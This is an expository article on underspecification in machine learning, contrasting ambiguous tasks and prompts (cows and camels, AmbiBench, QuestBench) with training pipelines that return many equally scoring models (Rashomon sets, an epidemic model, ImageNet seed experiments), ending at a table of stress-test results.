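# Underspecification in Machine Learning: Underspecified Tasks and Underspecified Models

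## The learning problem and the two uses of "underspecified"

In machine learning, a problem is underspecified when the information available for solving it fits several solutions that differ in a way people care about. Researchers use the word for two conditions. In the first, the instructions and data do not settle which task a person wants a system to learn or carry out. In the second, a training procedure can return many models that earn nearly the same test score but behave differently in other settings. The two conditions often occur together, and some papers use the word for both.

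School algebra can illustrate the general idea. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, including 6 and 4, 9 and 1, and −3 and 13, which together form a line. Adding a second equation, x − y = 2, leaves only one solution, x = 6 and y = 4. Adding 2x + 2y = 20 instead would not help, because it is just the first equation multiplied by two. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the same comparison in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where a system with more unknowns than independent equations has a whole family of solutions. Choosing one of them requires something outside the equations, such as a preference for whole numbers or a coin toss, and both have counterparts in machine learning.

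### From examples to a model

Much of the work on this subject starts from supervised learning, in which a learner receives inputs with the correct answers attached, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show. The aim is to produce a predictor, a function f that takes an input x and returns a label y. A trained predictor is also called a model. The designer first chooses a class F of allowed predictors. A neural network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its nodes, and F contains every function the network can compute as those weights vary.

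Training needs a measure of error. The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), compares the prediction f(x) with the correct label y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution P that the examples come from:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the pair (X, Y) follows P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require every photograph that P could produce, so training instead lowers the average loss on the available examples.

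A predictor could do well on those examples by memorising them. Developers therefore keep a random part of the data out of training and score the finished predictor on it, which is called the held-out test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual procedure: split the data at random, choose a class of predictors, minimise the training loss, then use scores on the held-out part to adjust the network's design and other settings by trial and error. The word "pipeline" covers everything from the training data to the chosen and validated model.

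A good held-out score is evidence only about a model's average performance on future data from the same distribution. It does not show how the model will perform under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the training data. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misnamed the animal in about 19% of new pictures from those locations, and in 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region, where the animals were similar but the backgrounds were different.

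Often several predictors in F fit the data equally well, but training returns only one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer that one over the others. It has the same role as the habit of choosing whole numbers, and it can come from the network's design or from the method that adjusts the weights. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that standard training tends to produce a predictor that relies on the most salient features in the data, without searching for alternatives.

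The random seed plays the role of the coin toss. It is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same data and code but different seeds will generally end with different weights. Whether the resulting models also behave differently has to be tested. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment on this question, in which fifty image classifiers were built with the same pipeline and dataset, changing only the seed.

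### Cows on grass, camels on sand

An example from Lee and colleagues shows both uses of the word. Suppose someone wants a classifier that labels pictures "cow" or "camel", and every training picture of a cow has grass in the background while every one of a camel has sand. A predictor that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background would both label every training picture correctly. The held-out pictures come from the same collection and show the same pairing, so both predictors score perfectly there too.

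| Photograph | In the training data? | Sort by animal | Sort by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | No | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | No | camel | cow |

If these two rules are the only candidates, the correct label for one picture of a cow in the desert decides between them. Like the equation x − y = 2, that label adds the missing information. Another million pictures of cows on grass would add none, like the equation 2x + 2y = 20. But the data don't determine the last two rows of the table, so four rules fit, even counting only rules that depend on the animal and the ground. The other two are "cow if there is a cow or grass" and "cow only if there is a cow and grass". To choose among all four, the learner also needs a label for a camel on grass.

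The two rules tie only because the animal and the background match in every picture. An earlier version of the thought experiment, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), puts *most* of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. If "most" means nine in ten for both animals, the background rule gets a tenth of the held-out pictures wrong and the animal rule gets none wrong, so the ordinary test is enough to separate them. A network may still rely on the landscape, as it does in that paper, where it fails on cows on sandy beaches.

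Such failures also happen in real systems. Beery and colleagues give the example of a commercial image recogniser that labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". We cannot tell from a few photographs whether the system's training data resembled the "every" or the "most" version of the story.

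The tied version can also be described as an underspecified task. The photographs and labels fit two readings, "name the animal" and "name the kind of ground, using the words cow and camel", and nothing in them marks either as the intended one. This is true before anyone trains a model, and it would be true for a child learning from the same pictures. The animal reading isn't correct in itself, since a person surveying terrain would want the other one. Teney and colleagues make a similar point about shape. A classifier that has to recognise birds in street scenes should go by shape and ignore the background, while for traffic signs it can be sensible to put colour ahead of shape. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier in the same position as the learner with the cow and camel photographs. It is trained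 on red squares and blue circles, and they write that the intended behaviour is undefined when it meets a blue square.

The same situation can also be described in terms of the models. F contains one predictor that sorts by animal and another that sorts by background. Their risks are equal, so a pipeline that selects on held-out performance alone has no basis for choosing between them. Which one it returns depends on inductive bias, and possibly on the random seed. This can happen even if everyone on the project knows that the classifier is meant to sort by animal, because a pipeline that takes in only pictures and labels does not use that knowledge.

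In this example, both descriptions refer to the same gap, which one missing photograph would fill. This largely explains why people came to use one word for both.

### The same gap in a prompt

Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, give people a second place to put a specification, the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as an input, such as text or an image, that a system processes to generate an output. A prompt is often a written request. It may also contain in-context examples, which are worked cases placed before the one the user wants answered. These influence the answer without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning adapts a model after its initial training by training it further on additional data, which changes the weights.

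Two in-context examples can reproduce the cow and camel problem. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built sentence-sorting tasks in which two features of each sentence could explain its label. Suppose a prompt labels "The researcher is in the museum" X and "The bear is in the meadow" Y. X might stand for a human subject or an indoor location. A sentence about a bear in the museum, like a photograph of a cow in the desert, combines a feature from each example, so the examples don't determine its label. An instruction that names the relevant feature would resolve the ambiguity without further examples, which a collection of labelled photographs alone cannot do.

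Unlike in the photographs example, a single trained model with fixed weights answers the prompt here. No pipeline is selecting among predictors at that moment, but the task is still underspecified.

### What different authors call underspecified

D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar risk. Lee and colleagues cite that work but apply the word to datasets, because several plausible hypotheses can describe the same data equally well. This moves the underspecification from the training procedure to the data it uses. Teney and colleagues use the word both ways. They define underspecification as the existence of several models with indistinguishable accuracy on familiar data, and they also call a *task* underspecified when the data do not reveal which features should count. D'Amour and Heller's plain-language account describes a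 gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces, which a reader could take in either sense.

In work on language models, "underspecified" came to describe the request. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a travel assistant whose developer asked for a friendly tone and personalised advice but didn't mention visas or bad weather. They too cite D'Amour and colleagues, for the older form of the problem. In their comparison, the specification of a traditional model consists of the training data, the architecture and the pipeline, while that of a prompt consists of instructions and examples.

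Later work on coding and agents continues to use "underspecified" to describe the request. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call a programming task underspecified when its description allows several feasible interpretations. In one of their cases, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, but the description doesn't explain what "maximum" means for such a list. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools, on jobs whose goal, context or constraints are left ambiguous or missing. *LHAW* (2026) removes similar kinds of information from long tasks.

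The model sense has also remained in use. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models, which score another model's outputs so that training can favour the better ones. The 25 models had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data.

| Work | What the word describes | What stays open | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues | A training pipeline | Which of many equally good predictors comes out | Model |
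| *Helping or Herding?* | Reward models on unfamiliar data | Which outputs get the higher score | Model |
| Lee and colleagues | A dataset | Which hypothesis that fits the data to prefer | Both |
| Teney and colleagues | A task or a dataset | Which features ought to count, and which model results | Both |
| Yang and colleagues | A prompt | Requirements that the developer left out | Task |
| Richter and Papadakis | A description of a program | Which program the requester wants | Task |
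| Huang and colleagues | An agent's assignment | Goal, context or constraints | Task |

A few uses fall outside the table. In linguistics, the word can describe a single sentence. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) contrasts the underspecified "Don't spend too much" with "Don't spend too much cash". *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the phrase to criticize evaluations that report results on a few selected instances from a larger family of tasks.

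Authors seldom separate the two main senses. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) comes close when it distinguishes the ambiguity of a problem from the uncertainty of the model that tries to solve it. However, the spread of one model's answers is different from the range of models that a pipeline could return.

Task underspecification occurs when the specification (everything the learner receives to convey what someone wants) can be read in more than one way, and the readings call for different behaviour. Model underspecification occurs when a training pipeline can return many predictors that perform nearly equally well on held-out data but differ in other respects.

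## Instructions and examples that leave the task open

We can treat a reading of a task as a rule T that gives a set T(x) of acceptable outputs for every input x a system could receive. In the cows and camels example, each set has one member, the right word. For a request to write a poem, the set would be enormous. A reading is compatible with a specification if it agrees with every instruction, example, label and scoring rule in the specification. The task is underspecified when at least two plausible readings, T₁ and T₂, are compatible with the specification and T₁(x) ≠ T₂(x) for some input x that can occur in use.

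The word "plausible" is needed because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. The labelled photographs also fit the rule "name the animal, but answer 'camel' for everything photographed after next Tuesday". If such rules counted, no set of examples could specify a task. Researchers therefore consider only a limited list of readings, often without writing it down, and two people with different lists can disagree about whether a task is underspecified.

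The condition about use also matters. If a camera will only ever photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal reading and the background reading always give the same label, so the choice between them makes no difference. Readings that differ may still share an acceptable output. If one reading of "summarise this briefly" allows 200 words and another allows 100, an 80-word summary satisfies both.

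### From tanks to "task ambiguity"

Researchers discussed underspecified tasks long before people wrote prompts. In a well-known story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classified the researchers' held-out photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

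The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which differ on whether the network detected the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. It suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. According to *Detecting Tanks*, the version printed in 1992 already called the story a legend.

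The story is still useful as a thought experiment. The photographs fit "tank or no tank", "cloudy or sunny" and "dark or bright" equally well. Some writers on AI safety called this an inductive ambiguity, because induction means drawing a general rule from examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, took it up as a technical problem, and MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" in its outline of a 2016 talk. The hoped-for system would detect the rival concepts and ask which one the person meant. Asking about borderline cases would not be enough. A network that had learned to use brightness might show its user a series of grey images, from light to dark. The user would label them all "no tank", and the network would learn only that a picture has to be very dark to count as "tank".

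In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) used the term "task ambiguity" for a problem in few-shot learning, where a system has to learn a new task from a handful of examples. They used meta-learning, which first trains the system on many related tasks so that it learns what those tasks have in common. They pointed out that even with the best possible background knowledge, a few examples may not contain enough information to single out one task. In one of their tests, the system saw a single point from inside a hidden circle and had to tell whether other points were also inside it. Circles of many sizes and positions contain that first point.

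They also built an ambiguous task from photographs of faces. The system received five positive examples, which shared three attributes, and five negative ones. Each real task depended on only two of these attributes, so three different pairs fit the examples. A standard method returned one classifier, which covered one of the three tasks. Their method drew several classifiers from the same ten photographs, and some of these classifiers relied on hats while others did not. It covered 1.94 of the three tasks on average, with an accuracy of 87.8% against 89.0% for the standard method. It usually missed one task, but it gave a person several classifiers to choose from.

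The ambiguity in these tests comes from having few examples, and more examples of the right kind would remove it. In the tank story, however, a thousand more photographs taken in the same way would not help.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) applied the term "task ambiguity" to prompts. Tamkin and colleagues say that task ambiguity arises when instructions or labelled examples are consistent with more than one task, whereas Finn and colleagues had considered only examples. Their definition also covers systems that follow a simple feature, such as a watermark, when the designer wanted them to recognise an object.

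### What a person asks for and what they would accept

Many requests have no single right answer, and Kobalczyk and colleagues give a definition that suits them. They divide a problem statement S into requirements R, which every solution has to satisfy, and context C, which may make some solutions preferable to others. H is the set of all solutions that satisfy R. H* is the set that the requester would accept, which the system cannot see. The statement is ambiguous when H strictly contains H*:

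H* ⊂ H and H* ≠ H.

In other words, some solutions meet every stated requirement and the requester would still reject them.

At least three kinds of program satisfy the coding request "Write a function that removes duplicates from a list, so that each value appears once."

| Program | Output for [3, 1, 3] | Output for [2, 3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each value | [3, 1] | [2, 3, 1] |
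| Keep the last copy of each value | [1, 3] | [2, 1, 3] |
| Keep one copy and sort the result | [1, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |

All three belong to H. If the list records the order in which customers arrived, the requester probably wants the first copy of each value. Only programs that keep the first copy then belong to H*, so the request is ambiguous. Adding a test to R can make H smaller. The test "[3, 1, 3] should give [3, 1]" removes the other two programs. The test "[1, 1, 2] should give [1, 2]" removes neither, because all three pass it.

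Someone who only wants to count the distinct values would accept any of the three programs. For that person H equals H*, so the same sentence is not ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues allow for this by writing the requester's preferences over solutions h as a product:

p*(h | S) = 1{h satisfies R} · p̃*(h | R, C).

Whether a solution h meets the requirements R is a matter of fact, and the indicator 1{h satisfies R} equals 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The term p̃* represents a particular person's preferences among the solutions that meet the requirements, and two people who type the same words can have different preferences.

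Taken literally, the definition makes almost every request ambiguous. The person with the customer list would also reject a program that takes a year to run or one that deletes a file, but nobody lists such requirements. A yes-or-no definition is therefore of limited use, and in practice we also want to know how likely a solver is to pick something outside H* and how much harm that would do. For example, many programmers would sort the list, though few would write a program that takes a year to run.

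### Conditions that resemble an open task

A task can be clear even when its input is ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of deciding whom "her" refers to in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence doesn't contain the answer. Finding it would take a fact about the scene, which more labelled sentences or a better instruction would not provide. An instruction could still say what to do in such cases, for example to answer "unclear" instead of guessing. If it doesn't, the task is underspecified too, because it could mean either "always guess" or "say when you cannot tell".

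A problem can also lack a value needed to solve it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. The question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with and x₁ the number she ate, the answer is y = x₀ − x₁. We know that x₁ = 1, but we don't know x₀. *QuestBench* defines a problem as a set of variables with their possible values, constraints that link the variables, the values already known, and a target y. The problem is underspecified if and only if the constraints and the known values do not determine y. A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine y. In Janet's case, x₀ alone is sufficient. *QuestBench* tests whether models ask for the right value, and all its problems need just one more value.

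*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to problems that lack several values. In one example, a player has to work out whether an animal that can swim is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A player who plans the questions in advance needs three facts to be sure of the answer: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal is the shark, the question about gills is enough. The number of missing values in a problem is therefore a worst case, and a particular instance may need fewer.

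Janet's problem can be read as only one task, but it gives too few facts to work out a number. "One fewer than she started with" would be a correct but unhelpful reply. However, Kobalczyk and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish this problem from the coding request. If R contains only what the problem states, every whole number from zero upwards satisfies R, but the requester would accept only one of them, so H again strictly contains H*.

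A specification can be clear but wrong. *LHAW*, which removes information from long tasks, gives the example of deleting the age limits from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which leaves "Find me all users". Nothing in the shorter request suggests a gap, and an agent that returns every user has followed it, but the person wanted only users aged 18 to 34. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' terms, H* is no longer inside H, because a list of only those users does not satisfy the request for all users. Choosing more carefully among the solutions in H therefore cannot help. *LHAW* looks for such cases by running agents several times and checking whether they all complete the same unintended task. It found 18 among 233 altered office assignments and removed them.

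Ambiguity in a task is also distinct from uncertainty in the model that answers it. Kobalczyk and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by how varied its solutions are, while ambiguity depends only on which solutions satisfy the requirements. A model may give five different answers to a long multiplication because it is bad at multiplying, although the problem has one correct answer. A model could also answer the coding request a hundred times and sort the list every time, but this would not be evidence of what the requester wanted. Varied answers may be a reason to check the request for gaps, but neither variation nor agreement proves whether it has any.

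Authors disagree on what to call these conditions. Li and colleagues reserve "underspecification" for missing information and use "semantic ambiguity" for a request with several interpretations, each of which gives a solvable problem. Huang and colleagues follow this usage and state that they study underspecification, not ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. So does *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), whose section on instruction ambiguity covers underspecified instructions that allow several valid interpretations. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (Jakovác and Telcs, 2026) instead separates underdetermination from inconsistency and from "contextual insufficiency", in which the representation of a problem lacks a distinction that the task needs. For example, a learner that can only measure the brightness of a photograph would lack the distinction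 it needs to detect tanks.

Missing information and competing readings are also hard to tell apart in practice. *LHAW* makes the same distinction as Li and colleagues and says that it studies missing information. One of its examples is "List top customers", which lacks a definition of "top". But a list ordered by revenue and a list ordered by number of purchases would both be complete answers, so the request fits the description of semantic ambiguity equally well. Often the missing information is what would determine which reading is meant. Janet's eggs are an easier case because specifying the number of eggs clearly doesn't change the task.

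### AmbiBench

The sentence-sorting tasks with the researcher and the bear come from AmbiBench, which Tamkin and colleagues built to measure how people and language models handle task ambiguity. It has six tasks, one for each feature. Each sentence contains one of three pairs of features: subject (human or animal) and place (indoor or outdoor), leader (religious or secular) and pronoun ("he" or "she"), or noun (proper or common) and verb (negated or affirmative).

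One experiment tested instructions using prompts like the example of the bear in the museum, with two labelled sentences and a third that mixed their features. The instruction either named the relevant feature or replaced it with the words "category withheld". Each model answered 720 prompts in each condition. With the feature withheld, the right score is about 50%, and people and many of the models scored close to that. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes in five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models that had received further training with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close to matching them. Other models did poorly, including davinci, which has 175 billion parameters but had no such training. The human results come from only 33 people, who answered one prompt each.

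Negation was an exception, because people answered all of these prompts correctly even when the instruction withheld the feature. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people, which would be an inductive bias that the models lacked. About eight or nine people saw each task in this condition, so the result is suggestive at best. These prompts specified the task no better than the others did, so if the result holds, people agreed because they happened to share a preference for the reading the researchers had chosen. The same preference would mislead them whenever the label depended on the proper noun.

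The other experiment withheld the feature throughout and gave up to twenty labelled sentences, in which the two features varied independently. We can work out how quickly such examples settle the task. Suppose that the label depends on feature A, while feature B is the rival. Each takes either of its two values with probability 1/2, and the learner does not know which value goes with which letter. B can then explain n labels if it matches A in all n sentences, or if it differs from A in all of them. Each of these has probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the rival survives with probability

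2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

The first example never rules out the rival. Each later one has an even chance of ruling it out, so on average it takes three examples, including the first.

Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with an ideal learner, which they call a Bayesian oracle. They describe it as guessing until the examples settle the task and answering perfectly after that. A learner can do somewhat better, because even while the examples fit both rules, the rules agree on half of all new sentences, and the learner can answer those without guessing.

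| Labelled examples seen | Rival survives | Accuracy of the oracle as described | Accuracy when using agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

All the models scored considerably below the oracle. After five or ten examples, the prompt almost always contains enough information, so ambiguity can explain very little of that gap. Most of the remaining errors must come from how the models used that information. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants, who were about level with much weaker models. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since their participants came from one survey platform and may have grown tired or distracted over twenty questions.

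The calculation depends on the features varying independently. More generally, if A and B match with probability q, the rival still fits after n examples with probability qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ. For features that match nine times in ten, this is about 12% after twenty examples. For features that always occur together, as in the tank story and the cows and camels example, q is 1 and the rival always fits, however large n becomes. With a thousand independent rival features instead of one, about two would still fit after ten examples, which is one reason a handful of photographs can leave a task open.

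Tamkin and colleagues also tried to teach a model to handle ambiguity. They fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks, in which both features varied, and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so practice with the format does not explain the gain. The model had learned something about comparing two explanations that carried over to new features. But all six tasks use short template sentences with two features each, so we don't know whether the skill would carry over to requests with many possible readings, or with readings that no one has listed.

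The models in these experiments are now several generations old. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a related failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using lists of products with their producers. One prompt pairs Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea. For the next product, the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, so that example fits both the producer task and the country task. Inside the network, prompts with such an example produced weaker signals for the producer task and stronger ones for the country task than prompts without one.

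Strictly speaking, this prompt rules out one of the two tasks. Apple is not a country, so "name the country" fails on the first pair, and only "name the producer" fits both. The model did not combine the information in the two pairs. One ambiguous example can mislead a model even when the full specification rules out the wrong reading, so a wrong answer like this does not by itself show that the task was underspecified.

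Tamkin and colleagues describe a more practical case in which the examples do leave the task open. An employee asks a model to write commands that create cloud storage for colleagues, and includes two worked examples. By chance, both colleagues have Japanese names, and both commands place the storage in a Japanese data centre. Storage for the next colleague, Margaret Richards, might belong in the same data centre or in one that matches the apparent origin of her name. The model text-davinci-002 made both choices, and it chose a different data centre far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. In a long command, the employee could easily miss the difference. When the employee added one example that used the Japanese data centre for a name of the same origin as the new colleague's, the model almost always chose that data centre.

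## Training procedures that leave the model open

Even when a team agrees on exactly what its model should do, its training pipeline may return any of several models that score equally well. To define this precisely, we have to say when two scores count as equal and which differences between models matter.

### The near-optimal set

The usual score is a predictor's risk R(f), its average loss over the distribution P. Let m be the lowest risk of any predictor in the allowed class F. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the near-optimal set is

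F(ε) = {f in F : R(f) ≤ m + ε}.

With the 0-or-1 loss and ε = 0.01, this set contains every predictor that makes at most one more mistake per hundred cases than the best predictor. In practice, researchers estimate R from the average loss on a sample.

Someone has to choose the tolerance. Suppose two models have the same true error rate, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of cases. Their scores on 10,000 held-out examples will typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, so a much smaller tolerance would mostly separate models by luck. How large the tolerance can be depends on the use, since one extra mistake per hundred matters little when sorting holiday photographs but a great deal in cancer screening.

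D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". The near-optimal set, by contrast, depends only on F, P, the loss and the tolerance, so it may contain predictors that ordinary training rarely finds. In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026), a deliberate search on a breast-cancer dataset found three accurate networks that relied on none of the genes that mattered in ten ordinary runs.

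It seems best to say that a pipeline "can return" any model it would produce under some setting of its arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. A pipeline with a fixed seed may return the same model every time, but it would be odd to call it well specified for that reason, because nobody chose the seed for its effect on the model's behaviour. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes arbitrary choices from those that developers make by convention or for a known effect.

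Many researchers call the near-optimal set the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. His example was a regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of them may fit almost as well as the best, each implying that a different set of variables matters. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that statisticians who assume a particular model generated their data therefore cannot determine which one it was.

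Breiman was mainly concerned with what we can learn about the world from a model. D'Amour and colleagues took up the more practical question of how the model will behave in use.

Ganesh and colleagues define the set slightly differently. They put two models in the same set if their scores differ by no more than the tolerance, and they allow several scores at once, such as accuracy and fairness. This is more flexible, but with a tolerance of one point, a model with 91% accuracy belongs with one at 90% and with one at 92%, even though those two do not belong together. Comparing every model with the best one avoids this problem.

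### Which differences between models matter

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. In a layer with 128 nodes, swapping any two nodes along with their connections leaves every output the same. The nodes have 128! possible orders, a number with 216 digits. These rearrangements do not make a pipeline underspecified in any useful sense, because no user could notice which one training produced.

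Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the near-optimal set give different predictions for the same individual. Ganesh and colleagues describe it as one of several forms of multiplicity. Models with similar scores can also differ in how their predictions are explained, how they treat different groups, or how well they perform on unfamiliar data.

On familiar data, accuracy limits how much two classifiers can disagree. If there are only two labels, the classifiers disagree on a case only when exactly one of them is wrong, so classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on at most e₁ + e₂ of cases. Two classifiers that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases, while two that are each wrong 30% of the time can disagree on up to 60%.

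This limit holds only for cases from P. Two classifiers can classify every case from P correctly and still give opposite answers everywhere else, as the animal rule and the background rule do for a cow in the desert. Predictive multiplicity on familiar data therefore tends to be worst when outcomes are hard to predict, such as whether someone will commit another crime, but the failures that D'Amour and colleagues studied can occur even in models that rarely make mistakes on the held-out test.

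### Two epidemics that begin alike

Underspecification does not require a large neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two unknown rates. Let s be the share of the population that can still catch the disease and i the share that is currently infectious. People become infected at a rate β and recover at a rate γ:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi.

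Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i. The number of infectious people then grows exponentially at the rate β − γ. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but they provide almost no information about β or γ separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β and γ could be 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.6 and 0.4.

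The two possibilities lead to very different peaks. The number of infectious people stops growing when βs = γ, which happens when s has fallen to 1/R₀, where R₀ = β/γ. To find i at that moment, we can divide the second equation by the first:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R₀s).

Integrating this shows that i + s − (ln s)/R₀ stays constant throughout the epidemic. At the start, s is about 1 and i is about 0, so the constant is 1. Setting s = 1/R₀ then gives the peak:

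peak share infectious = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

| | First epidemic | Second epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β, per day | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Growth rate at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Growth rate once 1% have caught the disease | 0.197 | 0.194 |
| Growth rate once 10% have caught it | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| R₀ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Peak share infectious | 30% | 6% |

In a city of a million people, this is the difference between about 300,000 and about 63,000 people being infectious at once. The growth rates eventually separate, but when 1% of the city has caught the disease, they differ by only 0.003 per day, which ordinary noise in case counts would easily hide.

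Doctors who followed a few dozen patients could probably tell the two epidemics apart, because the average infectious period, 1/γ, is ten days in the first and two and a half in the second. Holding out a random selection of the early days would not help, because both curves pass through those days too. Without information such as the infectious period, the fitting procedure still returns a pair of rates. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, that pair, and therefore the forecast of the peak, depended on the starting values of the search.

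### When the best score requires a misleading cue

A model can also fail in use because the held-out test rewards the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural conflict from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. A doctor may know things about a patient that a photograph does not show, so the ink carries information about the diagnosis. But the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis before any doctor has marked the skin.

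Suppose that the best classifier that looks only at the lesion is wrong 15% of the time, and that the best one that also uses the ink is wrong 10% of the time. If a near-optimal predictor is one whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best, every near-optimal predictor uses the ink. A team could retrain with a thousand seeds and get the same defect each time. It could avoid the ink only by accepting a held-out error rate five points higher, which most selection procedures would reject.

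Suppose instead that the lesion alone also allows an error rate of 10%. The near-optimal set then contains both predictors that use the ink and predictors that ignore it. The team could have one that ignores the ink without losing held-out performance, but selecting by score does not favor it. Only this second case is underspecification, though that depends on the tolerance. A team willing to give up five percentage points of accuracy would count the first case as underspecified too.

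Retraining can help distinguish an underspecified pipeline from a structural conflict. If the retrained models vary widely on images without ink, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail, the cause may be a structural conflict, or it may be an inductive bias that favours the ink in every run even though an equally accurate alternative exists. Finding such an alternative could settle the question, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

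Switching between equally good models also helps less when they share a defect. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about who should receive scarce places in a healthcare programme. They argue that biases in the measured features and the training data can make all near-optimal models rate some qualified people as poor candidates. Choosing a different model from that set would not help those people.

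### Fifty image classifiers and ten eye-scan models

A stress test evaluates a behaviour that held-out performance does not measure. Some stress tests compare performance across subgroups, some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, and some change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues built several models with one pipeline, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. They confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them all the same stress test and looked at how much the results varied.

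One experiment used fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All were ResNet-50 networks, a common design, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The stress tests used photographs corrupted at the highest strength available.

| Test photographs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
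| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

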